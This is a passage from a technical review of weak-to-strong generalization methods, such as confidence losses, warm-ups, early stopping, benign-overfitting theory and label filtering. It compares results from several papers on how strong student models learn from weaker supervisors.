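The student at 0.35 has corrected an error if the true answer is "no" and made a new one if it is "yes", but the loss is the same in both cases. Preserving the student's disagreements with its supervisor raises accuracy only if the supervisor is wrong in more than half of them.

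The misfit theorems don't settle whether this will happen, because the confidence term stops the student from fitting the labels as closely as it can. Xu and colleagues' argument for confident students doesn't settle it either. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which analyses how a small nonlinear network learns from a linear one, leaves the confidence loss to future work.

### Why the loss needs a warm-up

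With a threshold of 0.5, a student that favours "no" has the target (1 − *α*)*w*. The label can overturn this answer only if the target is above 0.5, which requires

$$w > \frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

At *α* = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, and a soft label is always below 1. If the student favours "yes", the target is 0.5 plus half the soft label, which is always above 0.5. So once *α* reaches 0.5, no soft label can by itself put the target on the opposite side from the student's answer.

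The warm-up gives the labels a period in which they can overturn a "no" from the student. The table shows how confident a label must be to do so at each value of *α*, and how much of training has passed when *α* reaches that value.

| *α* | Label needed to overturn a "no" | Training elapsed if *α* ends at 0.5 | Training elapsed if *α* ends at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.56 | 4% | 3% |
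| 0.2 | above 0.63 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.3 | above 0.71 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.4 | above 0.83 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.5 | impossible | 20% | 13% |

During the warm-up, the less confident a weak label is, the sooner it can no longer overturn the student's answer. Without a warm-up, the loss would reinforce the student's first guesses. Burns and colleagues replaced the language model's output layer with a two-way classifier, initialised from the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". At the start of training, the classifier had not yet learned what those digits meant in the task.

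Training ran for two passes through the data, so the warm-up ended 40% of the way through the first pass. The student therefore first saw most of the examples after the warm-up, when a label alone could no longer overturn its answer. By then, its answers to new questions depended on its pretraining and on what it had learned about the task from earlier examples.

Training on other examples can still change the student's answer, because all of its predictions depend on the same weights. If the student favours "no" and the label is 0.95, the target at *α* = 0.5 is 0.475, which is so close to the threshold that training on similar questions could easily change the answer to "yes". At *α* = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target for a "no" is always below 0.25, so their disagreements with the labels are harder to reverse.

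### Splitting each batch in half

Burns and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer on every question and then reinforcing it. If a student's predictions on four questions are 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden all of them to "yes", whereas splitting them in half hardens the first two to "no".

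The split can also push the student away from an answer that both models favour. In this small batch, the student gives 0.6 on the second question. If the weak label is 0.7, the target at *α* = 0.5 is 0.35. Training then pushes the student towards "no" because of the other questions in the batch.

Even when a dataset has equal numbers of each class, a random batch of 32 contains exactly 16 of each only about 14% of the time. On average, splitting the batch in half gives the wrong hardened label to about two examples, even with a perfect student. The problem is much worse on unbalanced data. If only 10% of the correct answers are "yes", the split gives the wrong hardened label to at least 40% of the batch.

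For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class proportions from the weak labels, although this isn't practical when there are many classes. The split made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it improved the results significantly in a few cases.

Yao and colleagues, who trained with small batches, found the confidence term so random and unstable that they reduced *α* to 0.2. With that weight and a threshold of 0.5, any weak label above 0.625 can still overturn a student's "no". The term slightly improved their students, and it worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

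### Results in 2023

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also didn't help, or hurt performance, on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

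This pattern makes sense given the two stable points. A much stronger student probably has the right answer to many of the questions its supervisor gets wrong, so reinforcing its answers preserves more corrections than it would for a student of similar ability to the supervisor.

The auxiliary confidence loss reduced students' agreement with the supervisor, mainly because they copied fewer of its errors. It also reduced the decline in accuracy that often occurs when a student trains too long on weak labels.

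Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with few-shot prompting on seven of the datasets. For prompting, they put five weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt and left its weights unchanged. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat naive finetuning, but finetuning with the confidence loss did better than either.

The researchers tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and the other 14 datasets, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from fitting the settings to the tests. However, they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development.

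### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler terms that push a prediction away from 0.5. One was the squared term −(*s* − 0.5)². The other was the entropy of the student's prediction:

$$H(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

(The paper prints the entropy with the opposite sign, which would reward uncertain predictions.) Both losses helped in early experiments with linear probes, but generally did less well than the main confidence loss when the researchers finetuned whole models. Such losses also gave poor results on highly unbalanced data, and when the researchers left out the balancing procedure.

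The entropy term has no effect on a student at *s* = 0.5, where the entropy curve is flat, whereas the hardened term pushes a student near 0.5 strongly to one side. If cross-entropy and entropy have equal weights and the label is 0.7, the combined loss has only one minimum, at about 0.90. Wherever the student starts, it ends up on the label's side and more confident than the label, so the entropy term can't preserve a disagreement at this weight.

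A third variant multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$\text{target} = \frac{w\,s}{w\,s + (1-w)(1-s)}$$

Training treats this target as fixed at each step. If the label is 0.7, a student predicting 0.1 has a target of 0.21, one predicting 0.5 has a target of 0.70, and one predicting 0.9 has a target of 0.95. The target is always closer to the label's preferred answer than the student's current prediction is, so the student can't settle on the opposite answer. However, a confident student moves slowly, much as it would under reverse cross-entropy.

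In early tests on two language tasks, this *product loss* consistently beat naive finetuning but fell well short of the main confidence loss. Using the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of their product didn't help. Burns and colleagues still thought the product loss might be useful for generated text, because its target doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

### EleutherAI's replication

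EleutherAI tested the loss on open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and used a held-out set of weak labels to decide when to stop training. Their model processed one example at a time, so they set the threshold using the median of its last 32 predictions.

Performance was measured as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets where there was room to improve. If the confidence loss made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur 13.5% of the time under one statistical test and 7.9% under the other. A simple count of wins would look more convincing, since 21 coin tosses produce at least 16 heads only about 1.3% of the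 time. The two tests also take the size of each difference into account, so the differences must have been relatively large on the few datasets where the confidence loss did worse.

The student had 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor. EleutherAI's rule of thumb is that training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the compute gap about 256 times. The largest gap in the OpenAI study was about ten million times. The confidence loss made little difference in that study when the gap was close to 256 times, so the replication is consistent with the original result, but it didn't test the large gaps where the loss had worked best.

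EleutherAI also tried several other ways to make the student rely more on what it had learned in pretraining:

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss | Added the entropy of the student's prediction to the loss | Not convincingly better than cross-entropy |
| Confidence window | Trained only on examples where the student was less confident than the median weak label | Not convincingly better than cross-entropy |
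| Strong-to-strong training | Relabelled the training data with the trained student, then trained a fresh copy, twice over | No consistent improvement |
| Probe predictions | Trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activations and used its answers directly | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better than the student |
| Filtering | Dropped the examples on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label, usually 10% of them | Worse than the standard method |
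| Relabelling | Trained the student on a probe's predictions instead of the weak labels | Worse than the standard method |

The idea behind strong-to-strong training was that if a fresh student copied the first one perfectly, it would do no worse, and it might pick up fewer of the original supervisor's errors. But repeating the process many times could lead the model to learn whatever pattern is easiest, whether or not that is the intended task.

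The probes used activations from the middle layer of the pretrained Llama model. One type of probe predicted each label from the 50 most similar examples, and the other was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For filtering, the researchers also tried TopoFilter, an existing method for removing mislabelled data. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the size of the penalty didn't clearly improve the results.

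EleutherAI suggests that standard weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. The breakdown by Goel and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their students were of similar size and also trained with the confidence loss, but still copied some errors that the same models could avoid. It seems more likely that these methods failed to separate the student's knowledge from the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI also concludes that anyone using weak-to-strong training needs some more reliable labels to check whether it worked.

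### An adaptive weight for image models

A fixed *α* gives the student's answer the same weight on every example. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight *β* that depends on the image. They wanted the student to rely on its own prediction when that was the more trustworthy one, and on the supervisor otherwise. With *ŵ* as the supervisor's hardened label, the weight is

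$$\beta = \frac{e^{\mathrm{CE}(\hat s,s)}}{e^{\mathrm{CE}(\hat s,s)} + e^{\mathrm{CE}(\hat w,s)}}$$

Here *ŝ* is simply the student's most probable class, with no balancing across the batch.

The formula becomes simpler if we write *s*<sub>*a*</sub> for the probability that the student gives its own preferred class, and *s*<sub>*b*</sub> for the probability that it gives the supervisor's. The cross-entropy with a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability on that class, so the exponentials are 1/*s*<sub>*a*</sub> and 1/*s*<sub>*b*</sub>. When the two models prefer different classes,

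$$\beta = \frac{s_b}{s_a+s_b}$$

When the student and supervisor prefer the same class, *β* is 0.5. When they disagree, *β* is at most 0.5 and gets smaller as the student becomes more confident. On a yes-or-no question, *β* is 0.4 if the student gives its own answer a probability of 0.6, and 0.1 if it gives it 0.9. The published formula therefore makes the student follow the supervisor most closely where the student disagrees most confidently, which is the reverse of what the researchers intended. The researchers' code may differ from the formula.

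*β* is 0.5 whenever the student and supervisor choose the same class. Guo and colleagues report that *β* equalled 0.5 on a growing share of images during training. They take this as a sign that the student was increasingly matching the supervisor's correct classifications, but copied errors would also increase the share.

In most of their experiments, the student also received true labels, which makes the results less relevant to weak supervision. They did run some tests with the supervisor's labels alone:

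| Dataset and student | Supervisor | Ordinary distillation | Fixed *α* | Adaptive *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32×4 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |

The numbers are test accuracies in per cent. The adaptive loss had the best score in all four comparisons, but it was never more than 0.3 points ahead of the fixed version. Its more useful advantage may be that it has no *α* to choose. Varying *α* from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the results more than varying the adaptive version's temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are.

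### Later tests on text

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used several of these losses as baselines for their own method. They trained a Qwen-14B student on labels from GPT-2 and from the more accurate Qwen-1.8B. When trained on true labels, the student reached 89.7% to 93.4% on the three datasets.

| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Adaptive loss | Reverse KL |
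|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 82.5 |

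The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six cases and almost equalled it in a fifth. But on BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, it left the student 2.7 points below its supervisor. The student could score 89.9% on BoolQ with true labels, so it was capable of the task. GPT-2's labels had probably not conveyed the task well enough by the end of the warm-up, and the loss then reinforced poor answers. The loss can therefore fail even when the student is much stronger than its supervisor.

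Reverse KL never gave the largest gain over naive finetuning on SciQ, but it was the only one of these four losses that improved on naive finetuning every time. The product loss did about as well as the main confidence loss, and clearly better in one case. Burns and colleagues had found less favourable results for the product loss.

On the two preference datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the confidence loss showed the same pattern as reverse cross-entropy. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six model pairings on HH-RLHF, by up to 1.7 points, and did worse in five of the six on CAI-Harmless, though never by more than 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues also found that the warm-up needed careful tuning, which is a drawback when there are no true labels to tune it with.

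### Many classes and unfamiliar data

The student's preferred answer always has a probability of at least 0.5 when there are two classes, but it may have only a few per cent when there are hundreds. At *α* = 0.5, the confidence loss still assigns at least half of the target probability to that answer, so it can make the student confident in a guess that was very uncertain.

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this setting on images of 345 kinds of object in six styles in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. The student was CLIP, with its network fixed and a new linear layer on top. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

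| Style | Supervisor | Ordinary distillation | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.1 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Paintings | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| Clip art | 67.2 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Sketches | 52.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.2 |
| Quick drawings | 46.7 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 47.8 |
| Infographics | 31.7 | 35.8 | 18.4 | 33.8 |

The confidence loss did by far the most harm on the two styles where the supervisor was right less than half the time. The adaptive loss avoided these collapses and stayed close to ordinary distillation. We would expect this from its published formula, because with many classes *β* is usually tiny when the models disagree, so the student mostly follows the supervisor.

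The loss can still work with more than two classes. On OfficeHome, a smaller set of images of everyday objects, Li and colleagues found that it beat distillation in all four styles, by 1.2 points on average. The supervisors there were right on 50% to 67% of the images.

A different change helped more on the 345-class data. Li and colleagues initialised the student's classifier with CLIP's representation of each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", then trained it with an ordinary distillation loss. Accuracy on infographics rose to 46.1%, and the average over the six styles was 64.7%, compared with 61.1% for distillation with a linear layer. Because the student's initial predictions already reflected what it had learned in pretraining, it didn't need an extra loss to bring that knowledge in.

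Jeon and colleagues also used both losses as baselines. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3%, slightly more than the adaptive loss did. When the supervisor had trained on a different kind of data from the student, the results were mixed. The confidence loss raised accuracy by about one point on wildlife photographs and on tissue slides. On satellite images, where the supervisor was only 26% accurate, it lowered accuracy by almost a point. On product reviews and medical exam questions, it did worse than naive finetuning in six of seven comparisons, by at most 0.6 points.

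## Stopping training early and restricting what the student can change

Reverse KL and the confidence loss change the loss the student minimises. A developer can instead keep the loss unchanged and prevent the student from fully minimising it, by stopping training early or restricting how much of the network can change. Both are standard remedies for overfitting, but the overfitting in weak-to-strong training differs from the usual kind.

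### Overfitting to the supervisor

A model usually overfits by memorising its training examples. It keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones, so testing it on held-out labelled examples reveals the problem. More training data reduces overfitting.

A student can overfit to its supervisor without memorising anything, because many of the supervisor's mistakes follow rules that the student can learn from fresh examples, just as it learns the task. More weak labels make this worse, because with an unlimited supply the student that fits them best is an exact copy of the supervisor. Held-out weak labels don't reveal the problem, since they contain the same mistakes.

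Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student's accuracy could fall even during the first pass through the data, and they found that it did. In reward modelling, where they trained students for a single pass, students not much larger than their supervisors typically improved until the end. The accuracy of much larger students often rose at first and then dropped well before the pass was over.

To measure how much this reduced accuracy, they used the true test labels to find when in training each student was most accurate. They call this cheating, because a developer without true labels couldn't do it. The table shows the gain from stopping then, in percentage points of performance gap recovered (PGR).

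| Task and loss | Compared with | Advantage in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, naive finetuning | End of training | about 5 |
| Language tasks, naive finetuning | End of training | 15 |
| Language tasks, naive finetuning | Stopping by held-out weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, large gaps only, naive finetuning | Stopping by held-out weak labels | 15 |
| Language tasks, large gaps only, confidence loss | Stopping by held-out weak labels | about 5 |

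On the language tasks, using the weak labels to choose when to stop gave only about a third of the possible benefit of early stopping. Training on those tasks made two passes over the data, so this gain may come from limiting ordinary memorisation. With the confidence loss, there was much less to gain from a better stopping point.

All of these figures are probably a little high. Burns and colleagues note that their accuracy measurements were noisy, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy.

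### Why weak labels don't show when to stop

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple setting to explain why stopping early helps. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training only changes how the random features are combined. The student has many more features than the supervisor, and it trains with squared loss on an unlimited number of the supervisor's labels. If training runs to the end, the student reproduces its supervisor, so it can only do better if training stops earlier.

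The explanation is the tendency that Nagarajan and colleagues described in distillation: gradient descent learns some patterns before others. For a very wide student, Oliveira and Paquette write the prediction after training for a time *t* as

$$s_t(x) = \sum_i \left(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\right) w_i\, e_i(x)$$

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is a pattern in the inputs, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount of that pattern in the supervisor's function, and *ψ*<sub>*i*</sub> is how fast the student learns it. Stopping early helps when the task consists of patterns the student learns quickly and the supervisor's mistakes consist of patterns it learns slowly.

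Suppose two uncorrelated patterns have speeds of 1 and 0.1, and the weak labels contain 1 unit of the fast pattern and 0.5 units of the slow one. In case A, the true labels contain 1 unit of the fast pattern and none of the slow one, so the slow part of the weak labels is a mistake. In case B, the true labels contain 1 unit of each, so the supervisor has learned only half of the slow pattern. The supervisor's squared error is 0.25 in both cases.

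| Training time | Squared distance from weak labels | Student's error, case A | Student's error, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In case A, a student that stops at 2.5 has less than a tenth of its supervisor's error. In case B, stopping early only makes the student worse, and the student never beats its supervisor. As in Li and Cai's example, a developer without true answers couldn't tell the two cases apart. The student's distance from the weak labels falls throughout training, so a rule based on that distance would never stop training.

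A stopping rule that uses no true labels therefore has to assume something about the task. Oliveira and Paquette derive one for tasks whose patterns all have the same speed *ψ*. If the supervisor has *m* features and an error of *E*, a good stopping time is

$$T = \frac{\log m + \log(1/E)}{\psi}$$

To use this formula, a developer needs to know the supervisor's error and how quickly the student learns the patterns that make up the task. For a language model, the developer would have to estimate both.

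In practice, researchers have used cruder rules, either using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop or training for one pass through the data. Neither rule shows when the student starts learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues listed estimating a student's error without any labels as an open problem.

A small set of trusted labels would help in deciding when to stop training, but perhaps only roughly. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart in accuracy, a 10-point advantage in PGR is only 2 points of accuracy. With 400 true labels, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions makes comparisons more precise, but the peak could still be hard to locate.

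### The limits of early stopping

In the random-feature model, the best possible gain depends on how good the supervisor is. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error, on a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could in principle produce a student with an error below 0.01, but a nearly useless supervisor with an error of 0.9 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.61. The limit doesn't cover a student whose top layer starts from pretrained weights, which may already contain much of the answer.

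Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping training at the right time can reach this squared rate, at least when the task has a single level of complexity. Their results rely on an approximation for large networks, which agrees closely with their simulations. They split the student's error into what the student has not yet learned, which shrinks as training continues, and the noise it has picked up from the supervisor's particular random features, which grows.

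The stopping time doesn't have to be exact. If the supervisor has enough features to learn every part of the task, the student improves substantially as long as training stops after it has learned the most complex part of the task and before it starts to learn patterns at the limit of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's error lies.

Tasks with several parts can be harder. In one of the paper's examples, the task has a large simple part and a very small complex part, and the supervisor can learn both. By the time the student has learned the complex part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the simple part. The best student's error then scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. Ignoring constants, a supervisor's error of 0.001 would become 0.00001 instead of 0.000001.

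In another example, the complex part is beyond the supervisor's capacity, so the labels contain almost none of it. No stopping time then reduces the error by more than a constant factor. Early stopping can remove noise from the labels, but it can't add what the supervisor couldn't represent. A pretrained student might add that itself, but this model doesn't allow for it.

### When fitting every weak label does no harm

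Wu and Sahai (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their student fits every weak label exactly and can still become almost perfectly accurate, even when the supervisor is barely better than chance.

Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples. The supervisor trains on a small number of true labels, then labels a larger set for the student. The student's training selects the classifier with the smallest weights among all those that fit the supervisor's labels exactly. The student could represent the supervisor's function perfectly, so limited capacity doesn't stop it from copying the supervisor.

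The number and prominence of the student's features protect it from copying the supervisor's mistakes. One direction in the data determines the true answer, and this direction is more prominent in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The weak labels contain a faint trace of it, which adds up over many examples. The student fits the rest of each label using very many minor features, whose combined effect on a new input is small. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*.

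On a new input, the student's score is the true signal multiplied by some number *λ*, plus random noise of standard size. Its accuracy is then

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\lambda$$

The student is right 53% of the time when *λ* is 0.1, 75% when *λ* is 1, and about 97% when *λ* is 10. As the problem grows, *λ* goes to zero if there are too few weak labels and to infinity if there are enough, so the student ends up either guessing or almost perfect. In small simulations with 50 true labels, accuracy rose gradually as the researchers added weak labels.

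The two theories differ in several assumptions:

| | Medvedev and colleagues | Wu and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Average squared error | Share of wrong classifications |
| Number of weak labels | Unlimited | Fewer than the student's features |
| The student's advantage | More random features | Features in which the true direction is more prominent |
| Training | Stops early | Fits every label exactly |
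| Result of training to the end | A copy of the supervisor | Near-perfect accuracy or guessing, depending on the number of labels |

Whether a student imitates its supervisor depends mostly on the number of labels. A student with few labels can fit all of them and still differ from its supervisor on new inputs. Wu and Sahai's proof requires a limited number of weak labels, and they expect imitation to return once the labels far outnumber the features. The results are therefore compatible. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also distinguishes between scarce and abundant data. Its students benefit from early stopping when data is abundant, according to Oliveira and Paquette.

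A supervisor that is close to guessing can succeed in one theory and not in the other because the two theories measure error differently. A classifier only needs the right sign, so a student whose output is one hundredth of the true value, plus even smaller noise, classifies almost everything correctly. But its squared error is nearly as bad as that of a model that always outputs zero.

Language models seem to fit Wu and Sahai's setting, since they have billions of weights and typically train on thousands of weak labels. The students in the OpenAI study still began to lose accuracy within one pass through the data, so they were learning the supervisor's mistakes long before the labels outnumbered the weights. This could happen if the supervisor relies on a misleading direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features. Wu and Sahai expect a student to learn to imitate such a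 supervisor, given enough labels. They haven't proved this, but it seems to describe a supervisor with systematic biases better than their main theorem does.

### Restricting the weights

Burns and colleagues also tried to limit imitation by restricting the student's weights or making the labels harder to copy. None of the following methods improved on naive finetuning:

| Method | What it does |
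|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Shrinks all the weights slightly at every step |
| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training |
| Low-rank adaptation | Allows only a restricted kind of change to each layer, in several sizes |
| Probing before finetuning | Trains a linear classifier on the fixed network first, then trains all the layers, to avoid damaging the pretrained features |
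| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the weights during training |
| Consistency training | Rewards the student for giving the same answer when a question is rephrased |
| Added label noise | Makes random changes to the weak labels |

These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers didn't fully tune every method. They think restricting the student further made little difference because it was already bad at imitating its supervisor. They expect restrictions to matter more where the student can easily fit the weak labels, which could well be true of human labels.

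This can't be the whole explanation, because a better stopping point would have added 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, so the students were learning mistakes that lowered their scores. More likely, these restrictions don't separate the mistakes from the task. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, limits how complicated a change can be, but learning a crude rule of thumb from the supervisor may need only a simple change. Early stopping works when the student learns the task before the mistakes, and a restriction that applies equally throughout training doesn't make use of that order.

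The result with added noise supports the same conclusion. The students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

### What the student's features contain

The most severe restriction is to fix the whole network and train only a linear probe on its final activations. Burns and colleagues compared this with full finetuning on some of the language datasets, using the largest possible help from true labels to see what the features contained:

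| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, true labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on true labels | 82% |

Since the probe was 10 points worse than full finetuning, the pretrained model's final activations didn't represent these tasks completely linearly. Finetuning the student on weak labels before fitting the probe closed 60% of that difference, so the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations.

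The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the same kind of student when it used its own output layer. Weak labels therefore seem to do part of their damage to how the student turns its features into an answer, while the features hold better information. Burns and colleagues mention a similar result from research on misleading cues, where models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

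This method still needs true labels, since the final probe used them. The researchers suggest finetuning on weak labels first, to make the concept more linear, and then looking for it with simpler probe-based methods. EleutherAI didn't test this suggestion, because its unsuccessful attempts to filter and replace labels used probes on the model before finetuning. The finding is also a reason to use a limited supply of true labels to train a new output layer at the end of training.

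### Pretraining and the course of training

Two papers from May 2026 examine how the student's starting point affects training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a model whose output depends on a single direction in the input. They represent pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled data varies most, and start the student from that direction.

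If the student starts from a random direction and the task is hard enough, it learns essentially nothing, even from true labels. If it starts close enough to the true direction, training moves it closer until the supervisor's bias stops it. The theorem shows that the student gets within a certain distance of the true direction, so it guarantees an improvement only over supervisors further away than that.

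In simulations lasting 2,000 steps, students that started well aligned with the truth (0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1) quickly overtook their supervisor and levelled off. Their error then slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. A student that started with an alignment of 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. The theorem explains the improvement and the levelling off but not the later rise in error, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

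They then tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, another open language model. Each checkpoint was a student that learned from a one-billion-parameter supervisor to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Performance rose with later checkpoints, then fluctuated around a stable level.

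The best students came from checkpoints where a linear probe could already do the task well. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy and was a better predictor than the model's pretraining loss. This is less surprising because the students were themselves linear layers on a fixed network. The experiment shows that weak labels are of little use before pretraining has produced suitable features, but not how a fully finetuned student changes as it trains or when to stop training it.

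In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the features change. Their student is a two-layer network pretrained on several tasks. It has learned roughly where in the input space the relevant direction lies for each task, but not the exact direction for the target task. The supervisor is a small network that specialises in the target task.

They prove that the student finds the target direction and, when training ends, still has the features it needs for the other tasks. In a simulation with two related tasks, the target features reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction after 10,000 steps, while the other task's features stayed at about 1. Under standard finetuning on the target task with true labels, the other task's features drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction before the student had finished learning the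 target features.

In the weak-to-strong version, the student trained on inputs it generated itself, nearly all of them relevant to the target task, and on a transformed version of the supervisor's output. The proof relies on both, so the weak labels themselves don't explain the difference. Choosing training inputs narrowly may therefore protect a student's other abilities better than the general weight restrictions that Burns and colleagues tried.

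Awano and Suzuki present their result as a justification for early stopping, but they don't show that further training would do harm. They say the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target task and keeps abilities that the supervisor never had. They don't show that it beats the supervisor on the target task itself, since the supervisor's error limits how precisely the student can find the direction. Their result also covers only the features. They don't analyse the output layer, but they warn that training it on the supervisor's outputs would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero.

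## Filtering and replacing doubtful labels

Early stopping, dropout and weight decay treat every label alike. A developer can instead look for the labels most likely to be wrong, then drop or replace them. This requires some sign of which labels are wrong, and the student must still be able to learn the whole task from the remaining examples.

### Keeping the supervisor's most confident labels

The most obvious sign of a doubtful label is the supervisor's low confidence in it. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same on the language tasks and the chess puzzles.

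The supervisors' labels were usually well calibrated, so their confidence indicated which labels were likely to be right. But soft labels already pass this information to the student, because a label of 0.55 only trains it to predict something close to 0.5. Filtering also discards good labels. Suppose there are 200 labels, with 85% right in the more confident half and 55% right in the other half. Dropping the less confident half removes 45 wrong labels and 55 right ones. The supervisor was confident about the errors that remain, and these are probably more likely to follow a rule that the student can learn.

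Confident examples also tend to be easy ones. Burns and colleagues measured the effect of easy training data separately, using true labels to rule out labelling errors. Models finetuned only on easy chess puzzles did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same models without finetuning. For the language tasks, the researchers rated each question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it reliably. With the number of training examples fixed, accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training set, though large models trained on easy questions often did well too.

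### Letting the student answer the discarded questions

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage method to try to keep the benefit of filtering without losing the hard questions. They worked on mathematics problems for which the supervisor writes out a solution.

In stage one, the supervisor answers each problem ten times. Its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer. The researchers keep the problems where this share exceeds a threshold and finetune the student on the supervisor's answers to them.

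In stage two, the finetuned student answers each discarded problem, again several times, and the researchers keep the answers it gives consistently. They add these to the training set from stage one and finetune a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

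| Models and benchmark | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Stage one | Stage two | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

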